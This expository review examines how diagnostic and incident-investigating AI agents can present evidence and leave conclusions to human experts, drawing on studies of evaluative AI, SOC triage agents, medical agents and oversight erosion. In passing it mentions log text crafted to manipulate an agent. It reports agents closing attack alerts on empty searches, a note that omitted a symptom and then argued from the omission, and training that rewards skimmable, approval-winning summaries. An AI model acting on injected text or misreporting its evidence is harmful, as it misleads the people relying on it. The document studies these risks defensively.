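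Miller compares two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always announces an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what the other person has in mind and gives evidence for and against it, but never offers an answer. When Miller described them during a talk, only three people in an audience of over 100 preferred Bluster, though what people like the sound of may differ from what helps them. Most decision support resembles Bluster. Miller calls this approach recommendation-driven and proposes a hypothesis-driven alternative called evaluative AI.

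Someone who receives a recommendation has to divide their attention between judging what is true and judging whether the software's reasoning is sound. The accompanying explanation helps only with the second, because it supports one answer and gives little help in weighing the others. People then tend either to over-rely on the software, accepting its output when it is wrong, or to under-rely on it, rejecting its output when it is right.

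Miller also cites research finding that experts usually begin with an intuition about the likely explanations and then look for evidence on each. In Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Software that supplies evidence against a person's hypothesis would support this habit.

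Miller illustrates the proposal with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, without ranking them, and the doctor chooses which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor combines this evidence with their own knowledge and decides.

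Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Recommendations may still be best for high-volume decisions. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting or rejecting an answer. A later position paper, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), proposes formal methods for representing arguments for and against each hypothesis, which would also let several AI models debate them.

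An agent that leads an investigation can't copy Miller's design exactly. In that design the person chooses which hypotheses to explore, but a consulting agent chooses which ones to put in its message. If the agent leaves out the true cause, a busy expert may not think of it. So when the agent asks the expert to judge the cause, it should invite other explanations, much as Ren and colleagues' robots offered "an option not listed here".

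### Experiments with and without a recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people without special expertise. Each participant estimated whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. A statistical model also made a prediction for each house, and the researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six.

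The software measured how far each feature supported each price with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a finding x and a hypothesis h, it is

weight = log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the payments agent finds that most of the refused payments are for more than £50. It gives this pattern a probability of 0.8 if the new limit is the cause and 0.4 if the release is. The weight in favour of the limit is then log 2, or about 0.69. The odds on the limit double from 4:6 to 8:6, so its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.57.

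One group of participants saw the model's prediction and the weights for and against it. A second group saw the same weights but wasn't told which price they referred to. The third, hypothesis-driven group saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the probabilities participants gave and the correct answers, so lower is better. For the groups that saw no prediction, over-reliance means choosing the same wrong price as the model.

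| What participants saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and its evidence | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The evidence alone, with no price attached | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The hypothesis-driven group made the best estimates without taking longer. It was also better at telling when the model was right. People who saw a prediction agreed with the model 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong. The hypothesis-driven group agreed with it 76% and 53% of the time, respectively.

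Which display works better depends on how often the model errs. Compared with a recommendation, the hypothesis-driven display reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and agreement with right ones by about 7. If those rates stayed the same, a recommendation would lead to more correct choices once the model was right about 76% of the time. The true threshold would be lower, because some people who rejected a wrong prediction will have chosen another wrong price. The agent that Ghosh and colleagues describe is right 45% of the time, well below 76%, but a more accurate agent might get better results by stating its view.

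Evidence can mislead people as badly as a recommendation can. For one house in a study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence pointed towards a medium price and strongly against a high one. In the hypothesis-driven group, every participant whose reasoning they examined chose medium, but the price was actually high. In the payments case, a complete and balanced message would not protect the expert if the payments log were wrong.

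*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included a group with no AI help, which Le and colleagues' study lacked. In Kornowicz's study, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. In the group closest to Miller's proposal, they had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

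| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz found no gain in accuracy from showing evidence. The group that had to click buttons to see the evidence had the worst average score, although the differences in accuracy between the five groups were small enough to be due to chance. All the groups with evidence took longer than the group with no help.

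Only 63% of the people with buttons opened the evidence in every round, so part of the group was often working without it. The AI model also couldn't have helped much, since 44% of the people working alone beat it. And with four estimates per person, individual scores were very noisy. The study shows that the benefit isn't automatic, but it doesn't refute the result of Le and colleagues, who put some evidence on the screen from the start. It also suggests that the agent should keep its most important evidence in the body of the message.

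In the newest of these experiments, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. They used a language model, GPT-4, to prepare the AI's help in advance and set its accuracy at 70%. One group worked alone, and another explored evidence without a recommendation. The other three groups received a recommendation, either by itself, with an explanation, or with a way to explore alternatives.

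Accuracy did not differ between the groups, so Benk and Miller looked at what kind of errors people made. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell a real theme from a false one from how much evidence they want before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into standard deviations, the two measures are

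sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1 and a threshold of 0. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones is equally good at telling them apart but has a threshold of −0.5, because they say yes more readily.

All three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold, by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone. Recommendations with an explanation lowered it the most. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. The group given only evidence was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for the group given only a recommendation.

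It isn't clear that the shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, did harm. People working alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a threshold of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards neutral. Whether that is good depends on which error is worse. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task had similar thresholds to everyone else. But similar thresholds don't show that the recommendations moved both groups equally, and none of the participants were professionals.

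Written analysis from a language model doesn't reliably make people more critical of a recommendation. In *From Text to Trust*, a 2025 study of income and reoffending predictions, adding such analysis did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, whether participants received it all at once or in stages. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that explanations make people more likely to accept a language model's answers, including wrong ones.

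These experiments support the claim that a recommendation draws people towards it, but they don't establish that people decide better without one. That pull is itself a problem for a consulting agent. The agent asks the on-call engineer whether a twenty-minute delay is normal because it needs evidence it doesn't have, and an answer that partly reflects the agent's own view provides less of it. The agent should therefore leave out its preference when it asks for a fact or a judgement. When it asks for approval, it has to state what it proposes, because the service owner can't consent to withdrawing the release otherwise.

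### Whether the expert should answer first

An agent may still need to share its view at some point, since the expert could find an error in it. As a compromise, it can ask for the expert's opinion first and then show its own. Le and colleagues' review of earlier studies suggests that this reduces over-reliance, but also that specialists who have already made up their minds make less use of good advice.

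*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American doctors. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they gave possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Some saw an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. Others answered first, using ordinary reference works, and then revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. The system could also combine the two analyses in a table that showed the evidence for and against each diagnosis and whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it.

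Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point difference in final scores could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9% higher than those who answered first. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the analysis.

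The apparent advantage of showing the agent's view first may not carry over to investigations. The AI alone scored 87%, well above the doctors working without it, and people's answers improve when they are drawn towards a more accurate adviser. An investigating agent usually consults someone because that person knows more about the question than it does, so drawing the expert towards the agent's view could make the answers worse.

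The trial also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's. When the AI went second, the doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the system's instructions told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Telling an agent to ignore the expert's view is therefore not enough. The agent should record its own hypotheses and probabilities before it sees the expert's reply.

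*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar pair of arrangements, using 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease and PULSE, an agent that searches the medical literature. In the serial arrangement, five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed it with PULSE's output. In the concurrent arrangement, three other specialists and three less experienced doctors saw the output together with the case.

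The serial group's first diagnoses were right 35% of the time on average. After seeing PULSE's output, the five specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses, and their final accuracy ranged from 48% to 56%. PULSE alone was right 57% of the time.

PULSE also led the specialists to abandon some right diagnoses. Huang and colleagues show how often this happened only in a chart, but their other figures can be used to calculate a minimum. The specialist with a correction rate of 47.2% began with 29 right diagnoses and corrected 25 of the other 53. That would make 54 right, yet nobody in the group finished with more than 46, so at least 8 of the 29 right diagnoses, or 28%, must have become wrong. The same calculation for the specialist with the lowest correction rate gives at least 5 of 34, or 15%. All five specialists corrected more diagnoses than they lost, but the losses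 were more common than Huang and colleagues suggest by calling them rare.

Answering before they saw PULSE's output did not keep the specialists' final answers independent of it. Their final diagnoses correlated with PULSE's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the specialists who had its output from the start. Accuracy was similar in the two arrangements. The comparison is weak because the groups were small, contained different people and were not randomly assigned. Still, it suggests that a person who has committed to a view may abandon it as soon as the agent disagrees.

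This matters less to a consulting agent than to a doctor's patient, because the agent can keep both answers. The fraud analyst's first reply is independent evidence even if the analyst later adopts the agent's opinion, while a reply given after hearing that opinion should carry less weight. It makes sense for the agent to record its own view, ask its question without revealing that view, and store the reply. If the two conflict, the agent can explain the disagreement and ask whether that changes the expert's answer. If they agree, it usually doesn't need to interrupt the expert again.

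### Two working formats

Engineers who receive messages from an investigating agent have complained about their length. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, describe an agent that investigates faults in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. It can read logs, measurements and system settings but can't change anything. When an alert arrives in the engineers' chat channel, the agent investigates and replies with an "operator brief", whose parts always appear in the same order:

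1. a title with the severity, and an explanation of the alert in plain language
2. the root cause and how it led to the fault
3. the main evidence, with a label showing where each item came from
4. a summary table
5. recommended fixes
6. a confidence label
7. a record of which sources the agent consulted and which queries failed, hidden until the reader opens it.

Senja and colleagues created ten faults in a test system. They report that the brief for each fault gave the correct root cause, although reviewers rated the details of two diagnoses as only partly correct. They showed some of the briefs to six on-call engineers at the company where they did the work. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, but all six doubted the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". The doubts were reasonable, since one brief included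 a suggestion to look for a missing file in a registry that had never held it.

Four of the engineers found the brief too dense to read under pressure and wanted a sentence or two at the top that they could read within ten seconds. One habitually scrolled down to the summary before going back to the beginning. The better message to the fraud analyst is also long for someone in a hurry, so an agent could show only the question and the reason for asking now, and let the analyst open the rest.

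The engineers disagreed about the confidence label. An earlier version asked the language model how confident it was, but the answers varied between runs of the same test. The final version calculates the label from the share of queries that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as past incidents, that contributed. This makes the label consistent, but it measures whether the agent collected evidence, which is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Under the published rules, both partly correct diagnoses would have been labelled "Very High" because every query had succeeded, while the three briefs with a lower label were all fully correct.

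One engineer warned that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several proposed a rule that gaps in the evidence can lower the agent's confidence label, but nothing can raise it above what the evidence supports. When the agent asks an expert a question, it could leave out the label and list the gaps.

Listing the gaps is hard because a record of failed queries can't include queries to a system the agent can't reach. In a real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that a program couldn't start because the system couldn't fetch a file it needed. The underlying cause was a storage policy that had deleted the file. ARGUS had no connection to the service that held the policy, and the brief didn't make that gap obvious. The builder has to give the agent a list of relevant systems it can't reach, so that it can include them under "not checked".

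Microsoft uses a different format for its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services. According to the product documentation, *Deep Investigation*, the agent forms two to four hypotheses, tests up to three at once and displays them as a tree. It marks each one as validated, invalidated or inconclusive, and the reader can click on it to see the evidence. A validated hypothesis can branch into more specific ones, up to three levels deep. The documentation gives no measurements of how often the agent's conclusions are right.

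In Microsoft's example, a program is using too much memory. The agent confirms that the program's memory setting is too high, at 4 GB when the limit for everything running alongside it is 4.5 GB. It rules out a memory leak from a recent release, because nothing was released in the past week. It can't tell whether a supporting program is using the memory, because the measurements are unavailable. It then recommends lowering the setting or raising the limit.

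The format makes it easy to see what the agent rejected and why, which gives an expert something specific to challenge. An engineer might point out that a leak from a release two weeks ago could take this long to show. The inconclusive branch also shows where a person could help, since someone who runs the supporting program may know how much memory it normally uses. But a coloured label can make a judgement look more settled than it is. "Invalidated" here means the agent found no release in the past week, and a reader who sees only the label has no reason to ask about earlier releases.

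## Leaving the conclusion to a person

An agent can ask good questions and still decide the conclusion itself through its wording. Suppose the payments agent records that refusals began at 09:00, twenty minutes after a release, and writes that the release may have caused them. A later summary omits "may". The on-call engineer reads only the summary and withdraws the release, although nobody has decided that it caused the refusals.

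The agent went from a finding to an action in four steps, and a rule at each step could have stopped the slide.

| Step | Payments case | How the agent can slip | Rule that holds the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Refusals began at 09:00 | It reports an inference, or a search that found nothing, as something it observed | Each finding has a source, a time range and a note of what the search covered |
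| Hypothesis | The 08:40 release may be the cause | It stops mentioning the fraud rule | Each hypothesis keeps its evidence for and against, and stays listed until a finding excludes it |
| Conclusion | The release is the cause | It drops the "may" | A named person accepts the conclusion, and the record shows who and when |
| Action | Withdraw the release | It treats an accepted cause as permission | Someone with authority approves this particular action, and someone checks whether payments recover |

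Zhao and colleagues describe what the record has to contain for rules like these to work. It should mark missing observations as missing, because otherwise a well-monitored component looks more suspicious by producing more evidence. For each hypothesis, it should list the symptoms left unexplained and the observation that would best distinguish that hypothesis from its rivals. A successful response from the software after an action doesn't show that the service has recovered.

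An agent can also name the right service without establishing how the fault caused the failure. On OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark the survey describes, accuracy was 76.0% for naming the faulty service, 61.5% when the answer also needed a verified causal path, and 20.7% for the complete set of root causes. An engineer who accepts the named service may wrongly assume that the agent has explained the failure.

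People can sometimes act before they reach a conclusion. If withdrawing the release takes two minutes and is easy to undo, the service owner may reasonably approve it while the cause is still uncertain. The withdrawal should then be recorded as a precaution. If payments recover, that is new evidence that the release was the cause, but it isn't conclusive, since someone may have corrected the fraud rule in the same few minutes.

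### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zhao and colleagues separate capability from authority by grading each system on the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. They graded the 22 systems in their audit on what each did in its developers' tests, not on what its design might allow.

| Level | What the system may do | What people do | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Offline analytic | Score or rank the data it receives | Interpret and act | 0 |
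| 1. Copilot | Retrieve, explain and recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out any action | 14 |
| 2. Read-only investigator | Choose its own queries | Approve conclusions and all changes | 6 |
| 3. Supervised operator | Prepare or carry out an action that a person has approved | Authorise each change | 0 |
| 4. Bounded closed loop | Investigate and take reversible actions from a list approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions | 2 |

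A system's authority need not match its capability. A level 2 agent may produce a sophisticated diagnosis but lack permission to restart a single program, while a simple controller with no general diagnostic ability may have permission to take one recovery action. The agent in the payments case is at level 2, so a person draws the conclusion even if the agent's diagnosis is excellent.

The evidence is weaker for systems with more authority. Of the two systems at level 4, Nissist was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, while STRATUS, which can undo its own changes, was tested only on benchmarks. No controlled study has measured whether either system helped real services recover faster or caused side effects. In the wider literature, Zhao and colleagues found such a measurement for one system, Narya, which predates language-model agents and takes preventive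 steps from a short list when it predicts that a machine will fail. No system was tested at level 3, where a person approves each change, although many companies would regard that as the natural next step.

Zhao and colleagues let a team take back authority it has given an agent. If engineers start overriding the agent more often, or the monitoring data changes, the agent should return to "shadow mode", in which it investigates live alerts but can't change anything.

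### An interview that withholds the diagnosis

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed test of a medical agent that investigates a case and leaves the conclusion to a physician. The agent, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical interviewing system AMIE. It questions a patient by text chat but may not give individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis for that patient or a recommendation about their treatment, tests or lifestyle. A physician reviews the case later and remains accountable for the decision.

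The interview has three phases. The agent takes a history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections and explains that a physician will see the conversation. For much of the interview, the agent therefore has hypotheses that it must not reveal. Patients ask about them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer, so a second agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and can revise it up to three times. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

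After the interview, another agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format whose four sections are subjective (what the patient reported), objective (any measurements), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (the proposed next steps). The agent writes the sections in that order and then drafts a message to the patient.

Vedadi and colleagues designed the physician's review screen with the help of ten outpatient doctors. The patient's main complaint is at the top, the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit everything the agent wrote and check it against the transcript, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient doesn't see the conclusion until a physician has approved it, but the physician still sees a recommendation, and recommendations influence people's judgement.

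In the experiment, patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

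| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

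g-AMIE's compliance differed from that of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants by one interview in 60. The raters found that g-AMIE had definitely given advice in none of its interviews, compared with 15% for the physicians and 5% for the other clinicians. But it is hard to tell what counts as advice. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. A single rater judged each interview, and three people who labelled earlier AMIE conversations during development agreed on only 80% of the turns.

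Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the experiment did not measure the saving. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. In interviews, the reviewing physicians described the work as demanding.

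Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the table as a contest between AI and clinicians. The clinicians had no training in this way of working, which is especially unnatural for physicians because they learn to connect the history with the diagnosis as they go. The patients were actors, the scenarios had known answers, and everyone communicated by text. The reviewers wanted more than the two follow-up options on the screen, and their edits did not reliably improve the diagnoses.

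The errors in the notes show why the transcript matters. About one in eight of g-AMIE's cases contained something invented or misremembered, a rate similar to the clinicians'. In one case, the agent left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, a typical sign of an inflamed gallbladder, and then argued that this condition was less likely. A physician who read only the note would find that argument convincing, but one who also read the transcript could see that it overlooked the pain.

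### When the patient hears the possible diagnoses

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, took the opposite approach with real patients. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 adults talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. At the end of the conversation, AMIE presented possible diagnoses as topics to discuss with their clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

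A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of clinical harm or serious distress, but never needed to. The supervising physician added something for the patient three times, including once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. Raters found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', but they judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

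The result is encouraging, but the study had no control group and excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The patients also knew that a physician was watching. Live supervision requires a physician for every conversation, so it loses the time savings that g-AMIE's delayed review is meant to provide.

In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to review the transcript or summary before the appointment. This did little to weaken their control over the conclusion in this clinic, because they then questioned and examined the patient themselves. A physician who works only from g-AMIE's note lacks that second source of information, so if the physician is too busy to read the transcript, the agent has in effect made the diagnosis.

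Brodeur and colleagues also looked at AMIE's internal list of diagnoses during each conversation. AMIE's confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not the final list was right, and higher confidence did not go with better accuracy. So an agent can move from hypothesis to conclusion just by continuing to investigate, and a rule that lets it conclude once its confidence is high enough would not prevent this.

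### Closing an alert that nobody reviews

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Most of its alerts are harmless, and the first stage of the work, called triage, is to close those and pass the rest to more experienced analysts. Zhao and colleagues define level 2 as requiring a person to approve the agent's conclusions. An agent that closes alerts without that approval exceeds level 2, even though it changes nothing in the systems it watches.

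*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) first tests five common ways of organising such an agent, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a recorded attack. Each version had to search the logs itself. The best one closed 40.4% of the attack alerts as harmless. Empty searches were a large part of the problem. When none of its searches returned a record, an agent usually took that as a sign that all was well, and in those cases four of the five versions closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents also searched no more before closing an alert than before passing one on, although closing an alert ends its review.

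AIDA divides the work among three agents. The Strategist gathers evidence and commits to a provisional answer. The Adversary sees the evidence and the answer, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The Judge then either gives a verdict or requests the specific evidence that is missing. Closing an alert requires positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a search complete enough to justify stopping, so finding nothing is not enough by itself.

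AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a large improvement, but it provides little evidence about the rule that withholds the verdict, because with GPT-4.1 the Judge reached a verdict in the first round every time. With other models, extra rounds had mixed effects. They corrected seven of GPT-OSS 120B's answers and made no correct answers wrong, but with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 and made 33 correct answers wrong.

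The Judge doesn't explain the fall in missed attacks either. It overturned the Strategist 31 times, stopping a false alarm each time. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system. A more likely cause is the Strategist's instruction to treat an empty search as a gap to fill.

The rule also has an exception in the third round, when the Judge has to decide even if important evidence is still missing. A builder could allow a third result, "unresolved", that sends the alert to a person. In the payments case, the agent would leave the cause field blank and report that two explanations remain.

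AIDA closed about 1,017 alerts. Seven of them were attacks, including all three alerts from one type of attack, service scanning. In a real centre, a closed alert may get no further review, so nobody would notice that the agent had missed every attack of that type. If an analyst reviewed one closed alert in 20 at random, the chance of finding any of the seven would be about 30%. For a 90% chance, the analyst would have to review about 28% of the closed alerts. It makes more sense to review a larger share of the unusual alerts and of those where the searches returned little.

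Adding more agents won't necessarily catch these errors. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a different recorded attack, it missed one alert because the Strategist had searched too narrowly and found only the original record. The Adversary and the Judge read the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the Strategist.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies that build the underlying models have published guidelines for model behaviour that favour leaving important decisions to people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) asks the model to raise concerns, request authorisation or decline rather than act drastically on its own judgement. During long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, but take particular care before a destructive step. OpenAI's Model Spec asks its models to stay within an agreed scope, which includes when to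 pause for approval, and to keep side effects small and reversible. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) ranks human control above finishing the task, so a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Anthropic's reasons apply well to investigations:

- The model often sees only part of the situation. The payments agent can't see a conversation in which the fraud team agreed on the new limit.
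- It may have no way to check what it reads, or a colleague to consult before it acts.
- Someone may be deceiving it. Zhao and colleagues warn that even log entries can contain text designed to manipulate an agent, so it should treat them as data and never as instructions.
- Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. If a company uses one agent for 200 services and it blames releases too readily, the error will recur across all 200.

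The first two reasons get weaker as agents gain access to more records and to people who can answer questions, but the last remains a good reason to keep a person involved even when the agent is usually right. People make mistakes too, but different engineers are less likely to make the same one on the same day.

These documents mostly restrict actions. They let a model state a conclusion if it is honest about its confidence. They also describe what the developers want, which may differ from what a model does during an incident. A builder who wants a person to decide the cause should therefore enforce that in the software, for example by preventing the agent from filling in the field that records the cause.

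### A conclusion held in name only

Even a well-designed field doesn't help if the person fills it with whatever the agent suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current designs lead to this because "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that an overseer has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and foresee the effects of each step, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. After many routine requests, people approve without paying close attention. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestions and stay close to the first answer they see.

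The longer-term problem is loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators get less practice as the system does more, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. An engineer who no longer reads logs gradually loses the ability to notice when the agent misreads them, and a new engineer may never acquire it.

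Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could in turn affect the agents. Developers train and evaluate models partly on whether people approve of the results. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, which would make careful review even less likely.

The parts of this argument differ in strength. Experiments support the claim that recommendations sway people's judgment, but the evidence that people lose skill is newer, and some of it comes from activities unlike an investigation, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a possibility.

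They propose six groups of measures:

- Add friction at important moments. The engineer records a view before seeing the agent's, or has to say what evidence would change their mind.
- Save people's attention for decisions that need it. Software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the agent presents related actions together for a single review.
- Monitor the quality of oversight. One warning sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Another test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches.
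- Train people, and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- Schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks.
- Give the role to someone competent who doesn't benefit from approving, and don't reward them for speed.

Several of these measures, such as rotation and planted errors, work even when the reviewer's judgement has already declined. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Planting an error during a live incident would be reckless, so a team would have to use past cases. The paper collects measures from other research and adds some new ones, but it doesn't test them together on people who oversee agents.

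Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that using them takes skills that people are losing. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on human approval can't fix the problem if the approvals are careless. This last point is strongest where approval is the main training signal, and matters less where developers can check results independently, for example by testing whether a repair worked.

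### What analysts kept and what they changed

Records from working security centres give some idea of whether people still draw the conclusion themselves in practice. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in the security centre of a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts and built an agent called the Companion. The agent searches the centre's logs and outside databases, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't change any system. The other analysts could use it during the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets.

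The analysts used at least some of the Companion's text in 91% of the reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They often filed the evidence almost unchanged but deleted the proposed action. This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, since people who approved everything would not have changed a third of the verdicts.

The analysts also had knowledge that the Companion lacked. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 alerts were about a type of encrypted tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. No database available to the Companion contained that fact.

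The changes went mostly one way, however. Analysts never added an action that the Companion had not recommended. The published counts also imply that they accepted the Companion's verdict on all 38 alerts it had called harmless. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody checked them independently, and any attack the Companion missed would be in this group. The study therefore shows that analysts would overrule an alarm, but it can't show whether they would have noticed an attack that the Companion had called harmless.

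In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. The analyst's own knowledge surely justified some of these deletions, but a later reader of the report sees a firm verdict with no sign that the evidence was inconclusive. People can turn a hypothesis into a conclusion as easily as an agent can, so the ticket should keep the agent's verdict next to the analyst's, with the reason for any change.

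The analysts used the Companion more after its evidence became easier to check. At first it reported its search results as text, and in four weeks the analysts used it on only three tickets. Then the researchers added automatic screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The language model could invent a sentence about a search result but could not produce the screenshot, so analysts could confirm the result at a glance. By the last week shown, they were using the Companion on 65% of the centre's tickets, though the researchers had also changed the layout of its reports by then.

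The screenshots don't protect against a misreading. One alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background on the detection rule. The Companion reported the malware as present on the computer under investigation, although it had noted in its draft that it found no matching activity there. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless.

The study also contains hints of the dependence that worries Mitchell and colleagues. Towards the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The analyst also said it took over the boring steps and left time to look at tickets in more depth. The three heaviest users reported saving roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but this relies on their own estimates of how long tickets took before.

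Four months is too short to observe whether analysts lose skill, and the managers gave only experienced analysts access. Most of the centre's analysts are students who stay for a year or two and learn by doing the work. Future analysts who start with the Companion may never learn which tunnels are ordinary, which would make them less able to correct it.

Banstola and colleagues cite a larger study by Singh and colleagues, who analysed 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly asked for help with understanding technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. This is reassuring about chatbots but applies only partly to agents. Analysts who ask a chatbot what a command does are still leading the investigation and know which evidence they have looked at. If they instead receive a finished report from an agent,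 they have to work out what the agent never looked for.

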